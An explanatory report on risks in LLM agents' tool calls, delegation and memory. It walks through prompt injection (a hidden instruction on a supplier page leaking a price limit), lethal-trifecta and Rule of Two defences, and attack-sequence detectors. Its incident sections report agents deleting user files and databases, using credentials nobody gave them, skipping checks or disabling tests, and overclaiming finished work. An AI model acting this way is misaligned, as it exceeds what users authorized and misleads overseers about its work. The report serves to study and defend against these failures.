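# Risk in the Intermediate Actions of LLM Agents: Tool Use, Delegation and Persistent Memory

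## What does an LLM agent do between the request and the final answer?

An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, that works on a task in a loop. It chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again until it has finished. Before it answers the user, it may open dozens of files, run commands, hand part of the job to a second agent and save notes for later sessions. These are intermediate actions, meaning anything the agent does before its final answer that reads or changes something outside the model. Any of them can do harm, even when the final answer looks harmless.

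*Trustworthy agents in practice*, a policy post by Claude's developer, Anthropic, names four parts of an agent: the model, the harness around it, the tools (such as email or expense software) and the environment, which covers the product the agent runs in and the files and systems it can reach. The post describes the harness as the instructions and guardrails the model works under. Engineers use the word more broadly, to mean all the software that carries out the model's requests, holds its permissions and manages the input it receives.

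### The loop

A language model on its own only produces text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, turns that text into actions. The harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's message, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message for the user, which ends the loop, or a tool call, which is a structured request with a tool's name and arguments, such as the shell tool with a command that lists a folder. The harness executes the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. One message from the user can lead to hundreds of these rounds.

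The harness, the program that runs the tools, makes no decisions in this basic loop. In the documentation for its coding agent, GitHub calls this program "purely mechanical" and says the model decides when to stop. GitHub also uses separate signals to show that an agent has stopped processing and that the task is complete.

In a short example session from Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a user asks an agent to fix failing software tests. The agent runs the tests, finds three failures, reads two files, edits one of them, runs the tests again and then reports in one sentence that everything passes. It was the edit, not the final message, that changed a file on the user's machine. Bolin similarly notes that Codex's main output is often the code it writes on the user's machine, even though every turn ends with a message.

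Some notation helps from here on. Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *ToolSafe*, write $u$ for the user's request, $a_t$ for the action the agent proposes at step $t$, and $o_t$ for the observation, which is whatever comes back after execution: a file's text, a web page, an error message. The history before step $t$ is

$$H_t = \{(a_0, o_0), (a_1, o_1), \ldots, (a_{t-1}, o_{t-1})\}.$$

At the first step, $H_0$ is empty. At every later step, the model chooses $a_t$ based on $u$ and $H_t$, so anything that enters the history can influence everything after it. The trajectory is the full record of one run, made up of the request, all the pairs in order, and the final answer. *AUTOSPEC* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) splits each action into a tool and its arguments. This matters for safety because the same tool can be harmless with some arguments and destructive with others.

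Real systems sometimes condense $H_t$. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, so when a Codex conversation grows too long, the harness replaces it with a shorter version. From then on, the model chooses based on that version instead of the full $H_t$.

### One task, step by step

In an invented example, the office manager of a small firm tells an agent, "Prepare the November vendor payments." The agent can read the firm's files, query its accounts database, write to memory and start a second agent that has access to the bank's payment tool.

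| Step | Action $a_t$ | Observation $o_t$ | Change outside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Read the file of November invoices | Three invoices, €12,240 in total | None |
| 1 | Query the database for the vendors' account numbers | Three numbers, all matching the invoices | None |
| 2 | Tell a second agent: "Get these three payments ready" | "Finished. Three payments, €12,240, all accounts match." | Either three drafts wait at the bank or €12,240 has left the firm's account |
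| 3 | Write to memory: "November vendor run went smoothly. Use the same process next month." | "Saved" | Later sessions can now read this note |
| End | Final answer: "I've finished the November vendor payments. All three invoices match our records, €12,240 in total." | | None |

The first two steps only read data, but they add the invoices and bank details to the history, and the model's next choices depend on that information. The database query was harmless because its arguments specified a lookup. An update command sent through the same tool could have overwritten the account numbers.

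Step 2 is a handoff, in which one agent passes a task, or the result of a task, to another. The agent that assigns the work is the orchestrator, and the one that receives it is the sub-agent. The sub-agent runs its own loop with its own history. Its request is the orchestrator's sentence, and it never receives the manager's words. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* points out that the orchestrator's instruction takes the place of the user's message inside the sub-agent, so the task looks fully authorized.

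Suppose the bank's payment tool has an argument called "submit". If the sub-agent sets it to false, the bank stores three drafts for the manager to approve. If the sub-agent sets it to true, the bank sends the payments. "Get these payments ready" could mean either, and the sub-agent can return the same report in both cases, which leaves the orchestrator's history $H_3$ identical word for word. Unless it queries the bank, the orchestrator cannot tell which happened, and neither can anyone who reads only the orchestrator's part of the record.

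Whether the second outcome is a fault depends on what the user has authorized, not on what the agent's credentials make possible. Here the credentials allow the agent to send payments, but the manager asked it only to prepare them. Anthropic's rule for reading such requests is deliberately strict and treats whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. For instance, a request to "clean up my branches" does not authorize deleting a batch of them. By that standard, the drafts fall within the manager's request and the transfers do not. A manager who always sends payments on the day they are ready might find the rule fussy, but the agent cannot determine from $u$ whether this manager does so.

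At step 3, the agent saves the note in persistent memory, which is text or records that it can write in one session and read in later ones. If the money went out without permission, the note is now a recommendation to do the same in December.

The final answer is true in both versions of the story, down to the last word, and it is all the manager reads.

Actual final answers are often worse than this, because they make claims that the trajectory contradicts. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve models sets of files to review, all small enough to fit in the context window, and checked the tool calls to see which files had reached the model. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent missed at least one file, even though a file counted as covered if the model had received a single line unique to it. Of those runs, 80.4%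 ended in a misleading answer, more often by claiming a complete review than by not mentioning the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file.

Agents' reports of ordinary work can also be wrong. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He et al., 2026) sampled 435 reports from real coding sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. An agent can also act on a mistaken belief about the state of a task. In a case from *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), an agent created two calendar events marked as confirmed and told the user that a flight booking was complete, though it had never verified the booking.

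These studies mostly find agents claiming to have done more than they did. The vendor agent instead leaves out something it did, and the studies' figures don't measure how often that happens. The remedy for both is to check the trajectory or the bank. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compares agents' claims of success with the state of the system. On one benchmark, it reports false claims in 3% of cases where an independent process could verify the agent's actions, against 44–52% where only the agent had control.

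### Checking text and checking actions

A chatbot's harmful answer does its damage through a reader. The operator can filter the text before anyone sees it, and a reader who does see it can still ignore it. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) contrasts this with an agent's tool call, which needs no reader and, if forbidden, may have irreversible consequences the moment it executes. A filter on the vendor agent's final answer would run after the money had gone, and would not flag the text anyway.

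The check therefore has to sit between the model's request and the harness's execution of it. Mou and colleagues write it as a function,

$$y_t = f(a_t, H_t, u, \mathcal{T}),$$

where $y_t$ is a verdict on the proposed action and $\mathcal{T}$ stands for the descriptions of the available tools. The observation $o_t$ is missing from the right-hand side because it does not exist yet. Whoever gives the verdict, a person or a program, has to predict what the action will do. The vendor case adds a further difficulty, since the decisive call happens inside the sub-agent, where a checker that takes the local request for $u$ would judge the call against the wrong sentence.

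The loop allows for such a check before a tool call runs. Anthropic's documentation describes code that can intercept, modify or block the call at that point. When the harness denies a call, the model receives a rejection message in place of the result. That message becomes $o_t$, and the run continues. The agent typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed.

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but most of that training and testing concerns text, and the habit of refusing carries over only partly to tool calls. Cartagena and Teixeira ran six models from early 2026 or before through scenarios in fields such as pharmacy, finance and law, with mock tools and users who asked for forbidden data. Every model sometimes refused in its final text while carrying out the request through tool calls. Under a system prompt that encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 attempted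 a forbidden call in 79.3% of the runs where it refused in text, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 7.2%. Blocking the calls reduced leaks of personal data, but the models kept attempting them at about the same rate. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest deterrent effect.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, isolated the effect more cleanly. They gave five open-weight models matched versions of each harmful request, with and without tools, and counted only the requests that a model had refused in plain chat. With tools available, between 10% and 52% of those requests led to an unsafe call. A system prompt that stressed safety reduced the figure to 3% for Gemma 3 27B, but it was still 39% for Qwen3-14B. These are fairly small models in a minimal harness without planning or memory, so the percentages are a poor guide to the best current agents. The results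 do show that a model's refusal in chat is weak evidence of what it will do with a tool.

### Four reasons for a dangerous action

The vendor agent could send money without permission for quite different reasons. Anthropic lists four such reasons when it explains what its automatic approval system has to stop.

The agent may be overeager. It understands the goal and tries to help, but goes further than the user would approve. For example, it sees that one invoice is due tomorrow and submits all three payments to spare the firm a late fee. This is hard to catch because it looks like sensible problem-solving. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a real case in which an agent told to set up read-only billing access sought a role with full administrative control.

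An agent makes an honest mistake when it misjudges what an action will affect. Here the agent believes the live bank connection is a test connection and submits the payments to see whether the bank accepts the file format.

In a prompt injection attack, an outside party plants instructions in content the agent reads, in order to redirect it from the user's task. One of the invoices might include an instruction in tiny print for any AI system to replace the vendor's account number and pay immediately. That instruction enters the context at step 0 together with the legitimate amounts, and a vulnerable model may follow it. NIST, the US standards agency, calls this type of attack "agent hijacking".

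The last possibility is a misaligned model, which in the standard case pursues a goal of its own. For example, an agent trying to keep itself running might send part of the money to a hosting company to pay for a copy of itself. Anthropic wrote in the auto mode post that it did not currently see this in practice. It later reviewed incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests. It found no goals beyond the assigned task, but still classed the recklessness and biased reasoning it found as misalignment. Reckless pursuit of an assigned task is close to overeagerness, which blurs the line between the two categories.

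All four reasons assume that the user has honest aims. Mou and colleagues, who work on attacks, count malicious requests as a separate cause, and the refusal experiments test this case.

Whatever the reason, the harness receives the same call, with "submit" set to true, and Anthropic blocks it in every case. But the evidence for each reason is found in a different place. Overeagerness can be detected by comparing the action with the request. An injection leaves its planted text somewhere in the history. Recognizing an honest mistake may require a fact that is in neither the request nor the history, such as whether the bank connection is live. A misaligned model may leave no evidence except the action itself.

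## Which tool calls are risky?

In July 2026, several users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reported that it had deleted files they never asked it to touch. The startup founder Matt Shumer lost most of his Mac's home directory, the folder that holds a user's documents, settings and projects. The agent was running on GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's newly released flagship model.

Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, explained the deletions in a short statement that Willison (2026) reproduces. The explanation turns on a variable called `HOME`, which stands for the location of the home directory whenever a command mentions it. According to Sottiaux, the deletions most commonly happened like this:

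1. The user turned on full-access mode and ran Codex without a sandbox (a restricted environment that limits what a program can touch) and without auto-review, an automatic check on risky actions.
2. The model tried to redefine `HOME` so that it pointed to a temporary directory.
3. The model deleted the real home directory by mistake.

Programmers normally redefine `HOME` to keep a test away from their real settings. The statement leaves out why the deletion hit the real directory, but one likely reason is that many harnesses run each command in a fresh shell, where `HOME` would have its old value again. The deletion command would look the same whether `HOME` had its old value or the new one.

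In Shumer's account, as summarized in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, Codex was in its high-autonomy Ultra mode when a reviewing sub-agent expanded `HOME` wrongly during a cleanup and ran a command that deletes a directory and everything in it. Shumer stopped the process, but only after it had deleted a great deal. Sottiaux's statement mentions no sub-agent, and the database's summary mentions no temporary directory. The two accounts could still describe the same event, since a failed redefinition of `HOME` would look like a wrong expansion from the outside. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* wrongly calls `HOME` a temporary directory variable. It normally points to the user's permanent files, which is why deleting it does so much damage.

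At least one report does not fit the `HOME` explanation. The developer Bruno Lemos lost a production database, the live one behind a running application. 鹭羽 (2026) reports in *危！GPT-5.6会自动删文件，AI初创老板痛失整台Mac* that Lemos had asked only for a small set of test data to try the application locally. The agent produced it, ran some tests and then began deleting data on its own initiative. Lemos had made a backup by hand an hour earlier. Vaughan (2026) writes in *The Agentic Blast Radius* that the agent had decided to run "destructive integration tests", and that every reported deletion happened in full-access mode without a sandbox. Sottiaux said only that this was the most common setting.

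OpenAI had seen related behavior before the release. Its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) warned that the model went beyond the user's intent more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, though still rarely. *大模型安全拉响警报* (李, 2026) retells a case from OpenAI's testing in which a user asked Sol to delete three remote virtual machines named 1, 2 and 3. Sol could not find them where it looked, so it deleted machines 5, 6 and 7 instead, and acknowledged only afterwards that unsaved work on machine 6 might be lost.

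OpenAI tests for destructive actions by planting a user's changes in the working files and measuring whether the model can finish a task without overwriting them. GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly below GPT-5.5 on this test. The score was a poor predictor of July's accidental deletions, because a model can preserve a user's edits and still delete the wrong directory. OpenAI had given earlier models extra prompts to discourage destructive actions, but relied on training instead for GPT-5.6. It is unknown whether the lack of these prompts contributed to the deletions.

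Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* reports that OpenAI has since told Codex not to reuse system variables such as `HOME`, strengthened its automatic checks on deletion commands and added safety training. Claude also caused a similar loss, which Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* attributes to a "variable collision".

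In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. According to the company's founder, the agent ran into a credential problem during routine work in a test environment, found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at the company's hosting provider. Deleting the volume erased the live data and its backups. The decisive step was using the token, which someone had created for a different job and nobody had given to the agent.

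*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The upload made harm possible by putting the package within reach of strangers. The same call would have harmed nobody in a closed test network. Anthropic found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

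### Six properties of a risky call

The tools in these cases were ordinary. The command that emptied Shumer's home directory is also the usual way to remove a temporary folder. Examining what each call does in its situation is therefore more useful than relying on a list of dangerous tools.

The risk of a tool call depends partly on whether anyone can undo it. Lemos could restore the database from the manual backup, but a user with no backup would have lost everything to the same command. Whether an action can be undone therefore depends on the surrounding systems as much as on the command. Even when it can be undone, the recovery may be incomplete, because a restored backup lacks the last hour's work, and somebody has to spend time restoring it.

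A tool call's reach is how much it affects and who owns what it affects. The command to delete one file may differ by only a few characters from the command to delete a directory and everything in it. Ownership matters separately from size because users can accept a risk to their own files, but not on behalf of a colleague whose work is on an affected machine or strangers who download a package.

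Backups cannot undo disclosure to outsiders. Once an agent has posted a confidential document on a public site, deleting the post does not remove the copies that others have made. The disclosure also doesn't stop anything from working, so the user may not notice it for a long time.

Credentials such as passwords and access tokens belong on the list separately because they increase all the other risks. A server that receives a valid token generally carries out the request, even if the token's owner doesn't know about it. The PocketOS agent could do little damage until it found a token. 李 retells another, similar case from OpenAI's testing that did not end in disaster. GPT-5.6 Sol could not read some cloud files, so it searched for credentials, found some in a hidden local cache and used them without asking.

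A tool call that weakens safeguards, such as turning off a log or skipping a test, may do no immediate damage. The harm comes later, when the next mistake goes unnoticed.

Lack of authorization differs in kind from the other five properties because it concerns what the user allowed. It can turn an ordinary business expense into a serious fault. If the office manager in the earlier example had written "pay these three invoices", the €12,240 transfer would still have been irreversible, but it would have been the right action. A user can also authorize something disastrous by mistake. A sensible rule is that the worse a call looks on the other properties, the more explicit the authorization should be.

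The table rates five common calls under ordinary conditions, including a force-push. Programmers keep shared code in a version control system, usually Git, where a branch is one line of saved changes. The server normally rejects an upload, or "push", that would discard changes it already holds. A force-push overrides that rejection and replaces the branch's history with the sender's version.

| Call | Irreversible? | Reach | Disclosure to outsiders | Credentials | Weakens safeguards? | Authorization needed |
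|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a file | No | One file, unchanged | None yet | None, unless the file contains some | No | The task usually implies it |
| Editing a project file | No, if version control holds the old text | The project | None | None | Only if the file is a test or a security setting | The task usually implies it |
| Force-pushing over a shared branch | Often | Everyone who works on the branch | None beyond those with access | The user's repository login | Yes, it overrides the server's refusal | Explicit |
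| Emailing a customer | Yes | The customer and the firm | Yes | The user's email account | No | Explicit, for recipient and content |
| Making a payment | Usually | The firm's money | Payment details | Access to the bank account | Only if it skips an approval | Explicit, for payee and amount |

Reading and editing rate low in risk, and the other three calls rate high for different reasons. The email may be impossible to take back even if it contains nothing sensitive. Anthropic makes a similar distinction in its coding agent, Claude Code. The automatic approval mode lets file reads and edits inside the project run without further review, and sends shell commands, web requests and most other calls to a classifier.

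The ratings are only starting points, because the risk also depends on what the tool acts on. Reading a file of passwords is riskier than reading a recipe, and editing a company's payroll script has effects well beyond the project.

### From an incident log to a set of rules

In its post on auto mode, Anthropic describes five cases adapted from an internal log of agent misbehavior. They are smaller than the accidents above and probably more typical.

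Two of these cases began with a vague request. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent listed the branches on the remote server, matched their names against a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Another user said "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared computing cluster, chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to somebody else. In both cases, as when Sol substituted virtual machines, the agent guessed what the request had left out and acted as if the user had specified it.

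OpenAI similarly warns in its documentation for an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, that "clean the folder" and "reset the branch" can hide commands that destroy data. It had also observed that Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they found edits the user had made during the run.

Two more cases in Anthropic's log began with an obstacle. One agent hit a login error and began searching settings and configuration files for other access tokens. Another agent's deployment command failed a preliminary check, so the agent ran it again with an option that skipped the check. In the remaining case, an agent prepared to share a script for debugging through GitHub Gist, a web service for sharing text and code, although the user might have considered the script confidential.

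By default, auto mode has more than twenty rules for blocking calls, in four groups. Anthropic does not say which group each of the five cases belongs to, but the wording of the rules makes it fairly clear.

| Group of rules | Examples of what the rules block | Matching cases from the log |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy or exfiltrate | Force-pushing over history, mass deletion of cloud storage, sending internal data outside | Branch deletion, script sharing |
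| Degrade security posture | Disabling logs, installing lasting access to a machine, changing the agent's own permissions | None of the five |
| Cross trust boundaries | Running code from outside repositories, searching credential stores, sending data to a service the user never named | Credential search, script sharing |
| Bypass review or affect others | Pushing directly to the main branch, deploying to production, changing jobs the agent did not create | Guessed job name, skipped check |

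The groups cover most of the six properties, with some overlap, but lack of authorization has no group of its own. The classifier checks a call against the block rules, then against a short list of exceptions, such as installing software that the project already declares, and finally checks whether what the user said authorizes it. A force-push can therefore match a block rule and still go ahead if the user explicitly asked for it. How often the classifier judges authorization correctly is a separate question, as is how to handle commands whose text hides what they will do.

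In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied what agents do when they meet an obstacle. They took software repair tasks that agents could solve and broke the environment in various ways, such as making the source folder read-only. For most kinds of fault, they then marked the step at which the agent had seen enough to know what the situation called for. In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash had the evidence by step 5 that only a person could restore its access to the folder. It kept trying to write to the folder, attempted to gain administrator rights and to read protected credentials, and disabled the failing test. It stopped only when it ran out of steps.

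Such behavior was uncommon across the eight models and 19,371 runs. Every unsafe request that the researchers detected came after the agent had enough evidence to identify what was wrong. When the researchers added a tool for handing the problem to a human, and told the models that leaving a task unfinished was acceptable, the share of runs with unsafe requests after that point fell from 3.89% to 0.68%. Agents may therefore sometimes search for credentials or switch off tests because their setup gives them no acceptable way to stop. One model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, rarely used the new tool and hardly improved.

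### How common are risky calls?

The best public figures come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Anthropic had Claude classify a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which other companies use to build products on Claude. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way.

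In absolute terms, 0.8% of the sample is about 8,000 calls. A small share of calls can also mean a large share of runs. If every call had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, the probability of at least one irreversible action in a run of 100 calls would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.008)^{100} \approx 0.55.$$

Real calls are not independent. An agent that answers customers' email takes irreversible steps all day, while one that edits code may go weeks without any. Still, the calculation is a reason not to treat 0.8% as the risk of a whole task.

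The 73% figure for human involvement is probably too high. Anthropic checked the classifications by hand and found that when Claude classified a call as having no human involvement, it was nearly always right, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. So at least 27% of calls probably ran without human involvement. Involvement also does not necessarily mean that a person looked at the call before it ran.

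Humans were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who give agents more freedom. Data from Claude Code give the second explanation some support. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 previous sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they had not stopped monitoring it.

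Irreversibility is only one of the six properties, and the study has no figure for unauthorized calls. But Claude scored each call's overall risk from 1 (no consequences if something goes wrong) to 10 (substantial harm), and Anthropic averaged the scores over groups of similar calls. Retrieving and displaying patients' medical records averaged 4.4, compared with 2.2 for cryptocurrency trading. Displaying a record can disclose a lot of private information, even though it doesn't change the hospital's database. The highest average in Anthropic's published examples was 6.0, for building hidden backdoors to steal access keys, though Anthropic believes that many of these calls came from security evaluations.

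The data are seriously limited because Claude could not tell whether a trade or a theft was real or simulated, and privacy rules kept Anthropic's researchers from inspecting the underlying records. A model made all the classifications, and a sample of a million calls does not correct its consistent mistakes. The sample also covers only one provider from late 2025 to early 2026, when software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls. Code is unusually easy to restore, so the share of irreversible calls could well rise as agents move into sales, finance or medicine.

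Anthropic also had to assess each API call separately because it had no reliable way to link calls into sessions. Claude could read the conversation that led up to a call, but harm that builds up over several calls that each look harmless would be missing from these figures.

### When the same request becomes more dangerous

The properties of a call can change while the user's request stays the same. In *AURA-Eval*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents notice such changes. They started from 157 recorded runs in which ordinary use, without an attacker, had led to a risk. They cut each recording at a decision point, changed one feature of the situation and asked a model for its next thought and action. In one example, the user asks the agent to shut down a computer at midnight. The computer is running a video editor in the original version and an intensive-care monitor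 in the altered one.

The researchers varied six features. One is reversibility, discussed above. Three are aspects of what this section has called reach: how many people or things the action affects, how vulnerable they are, and how much else depends on them. The other two are the harmfulness of the output itself (such as a scheduling error or a leaked password) and oversight, meaning whether anyone can review or stop the action before it takes effect.

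An agent could score perfectly on a naive version of this test by refusing everything. To prevent that, the researchers defined two sets for each situation: $F$, the actions that do what the user asked, and $S$, the actions that avoid the risk. If

$$F \cap S \neq \emptyset,$$

the agent can fulfill the request safely, and refusing is unhelpful. If the intersection is empty, the agent has to ask, propose something else or refuse. Many situations came in matched pairs, one of each type.

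All 20 models acted unsafely more often when there was no safe way to fulfill the request. For the leading models, the rate rose from 5.4–7.4% to 26.8–40.0%. For general open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, it rose from 12.0–21.5% to 57.9–82.6%. Models are evidently better at taking a safe route when one exists than at stopping when none does. Sol had no safe route when it could not find machines 1, 2 and 3. When there was no safe route, the leading models' most common response was to suggest an alternative (26.7–31.0% of cases) rather than to refuse.

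Recognizing the danger helped but did not reliably prevent unsafe actions. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, still acted unsafely in about half of the cases where it had described the consequences in its reasoning.

A panel of three language models decided which actions were unsafe. When the researchers compared a larger panel of five with human judges, the panel and the humans agreed on 66 of 84 actions. That agreement is too low to rank models a few points apart, but judging errors are unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 7% to 27%. The test also covers only a single decision. None of the actions ran, and a real harness or user might have stopped some of them.

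Removing the opportunity for review led models to act unsafely in 45 of 86 cases (52.3%) that they had previously handled safely. Increasing the number of people or things affected had a much smaller effect, turning 14 of 78 safe cases (17.9%) unsafe. Ideally, an agent would be more careful without review, since nobody can stop it from making a mistake.

The numbers are small, and in at least one example the researchers changed authorization as well as oversight. Models that had first held back from sending customers' personal data outside the company sent it once the user had approved the sharing in advance and then become unavailable. An agent that follows the user's approval is not obviously ignoring a risk, although the customers whose data was shared had not approved it.

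## How do steps that look harmless add up to harm?

Suppose the office manager from the earlier example tells the agent, "Write to our cleaning company and ask for a better price." The cleaning company wants €2,400 a month. The agent is allowed to read the firm's supplier files, open web pages and send email, all of which are reasonable for this task.

The agent first reads the supplier file, which contains a private note that the firm would pay up to €2,300. It then opens the cleaning company's price page, where somebody has hidden an instruction telling AI agents to start by naming the highest price their client would accept. Finally, it emails the company an offer.

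| Step | Call | Private data held before the call | Text read before the call | How the call looks by itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Read the supplier file | None | The manager's request | A routine lookup |
| 1 | Open the price page | The €2,300 limit | The request and the supplier file | A visit to a public page |
| 2 | Email the company: "We can offer €2,300 a month" | The €2,300 limit | The request, the supplier file and the price page | A plausible offer to a known supplier |

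The email gives away the firm's negotiating position, but a checker can't tell that without knowing about the private note. The same email would be correct if the manager had decided to offer €2,300.

That is the basic reason permitted calls can produce a forbidden outcome. A check that depends only on the call, $f(a_t)$, must return the same result whenever $a_t$ is the same, so it will either let the leak through or block the legitimate offer. Telling them apart requires the history $H_t$, what the manager authorized, or both.

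The agent could also make this mistake without an attacker. It might name the limit because it expects a generous offer to settle the matter quickly. The column on private data would still show the problem, but a search for planted instructions would find nothing.

### How a tool result becomes an instruction

The prompt injection in this example begins when the agent makes a normal tool call to fetch the price page, and the page's text enters the context as $o_1$. The model's input now contains the manager's request, the supplier file and the hidden instruction. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, explains that all of this reaches the model as a single sequence of tokens, the small units of text that it processes. Models are useful because they follow instructions in ordinary language, but they cannot reliably tell whose instructions they should follow.

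If the model treats the hidden sentence as part of its task, it chooses a different $a_2$. The harness then sends the email from the firm's account as it would any other, so the attacker doesn't need a password.

The planted text stays in the history, so it may influence a call many steps later, or in another session if the agent saves the text to memory.

Much of the testing of such attacks goes back to a 2024 benchmark. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built a simulated workspace, Slack team, travel agency and bank, and hid attack text in the data that the tools return. They paired each user task with each attacker goal in the same environment, which gives

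$$40 \cdot 6 + 21 \cdot 5 + 20 \cdot 7 + 16 \cdot 9 = 629$$

test cases. Ordinary code then inspects the result, for example to see whether money has left the account. The researchers avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too.

In 2024, injection attacks succeeded in less than 25% of cases against the best-performing agents, and in 8% when a separate detector screened for them. They rarely worked when the attacker's goal was obviously sensitive, such as emailing an authentication code. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, perhaps because weak models often failed at the attacker's task as well as the user's.

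Those models are long out of date, but the benchmark is still in use. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports that it has more than 900 pairings, and *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran 13 models on it. *StepGuard* (2026) also uses AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. Some third-party instructions in AgentDyn are helpful, so an agent that ignored every instruction it found in a document would presumably do badly.

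### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An agent with all three, such as the cleaning agent, can read an attacker's instruction, collect the user's data and send it out.

A single tool can supply the whole combination. Willison describes a GitHub connector that could read public issues written by anyone, access private code, and publish changes containing that code. Opening a web page can also send data out, because the address the agent requests can contain it. The cleaning agent could have leaked the limit this way at step 1, before it wrote any email.

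Willison advises users to avoid the combination altogether, because filters that catch 95% of attacks are not good enough when attackers can keep trying. If each attempt independently had a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 14 attempts would be about 51%. Real attackers also learn from their failures. *Prompt injection* (Willison, 2025) discusses an experiment in which researchers adapted their attacks to 12 published defenses against injections and jailbreaks, and got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

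The trifecta covers only the theft of data. An attacker who wants the agent to delete files needs no outward channel. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) therefore widens the last condition. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it changes state or communicates externally.

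An agent that needs all three should run only under supervision, such as human approval. Meta borrowed the rule's form from the Chromium browser project. *Chromium Docs* (Willison, 2025) quotes Chromium's rule, which lets programmers combine any two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege, but not all three.

The firm could follow Meta's rule by keeping the agent away from the price page, letting it negotiate without seeing the supplier file, or having the manager approve the email. Meta also suggests limiting messages to trusted recipients, but that would not help here because the cleaning company is both the intended recipient and the likely author of the planted text.

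The agent's configuration may change during a session. For example, the agent could research prices on the web and then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files. This control requires software that tracks what the agent has already done, as some permission systems do.

Willison welcomed the rule but objected to Meta's diagram labeling A and C together "safe", because an agent that reads hostile text and can change things may do harm even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B includes any sensitive system, so an agent without B can only change things that don't matter much. Meta still changed the label to "lower risk".

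The more serious gap is that the rule does not prevent destructive acts that need no attacker. One of Meta's examples of an acceptable design is a coding agent that can reach production systems (B) and change them (C) but reads only trusted data (no A). The agents that deleted Lemos's database and PocketOS's storage also had B and C, and neither account mentions planted text. Removing A would not have prevented either deletion. Meta acknowledges that its rule does not protect against agent mistakes or excessive privileges.

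### Seven dangerous sequences

Both rules concern what an agent can do. Another approach is to examine which actions it has already taken, and in what order. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes a program that checks each call before it runs and also searches the session's history for seven sequences modeled on known attack techniques.

| Sequence | Steps, in order |
|---|---|
| Data exfiltration | Read sensitive data, encode it, send it outside |
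| Credential harvesting | Search for credentials, read them, transmit them |
| Persistence installation | Download a script, install it, change its permissions |
| Privilege escalation | Explore the system, modify permissions, run a privileged command |
| Supply-chain attack | Open the project's list of outside packages, add one, install it |
| Reverse shell (remote control of a machine) | Explore the network, start a listening program, connect it to a command line |
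| Data destruction | List the data, disable a safeguard, delete in bulk |

Each step in a sequence has a text pattern and usually a type of action. The detector scans forward for the first action that fits step one, then searches only later actions for step two, and so on, so unrelated actions may come in between. When the number of matched steps reaches a set minimum, the detector raises the risk rating of the current call.

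Suppose an agent reads a file of passwords, runs some tests, encodes the file and then proposes to post it to an outside address. The detector finds the exfiltration sequence despite the tests in the middle. If the agent posts something first and reads the passwords afterwards, the full sequence correctly does not match, because the post could not have contained the passwords.

The detector tracks the order of actions but not the movement of data. An agent that reads a password to log in to a database, then encodes and uploads an unrelated picture, could trigger an alarm even though no password has left the machine. The supply-chain sequence also matches what programmers do whenever they add a library.

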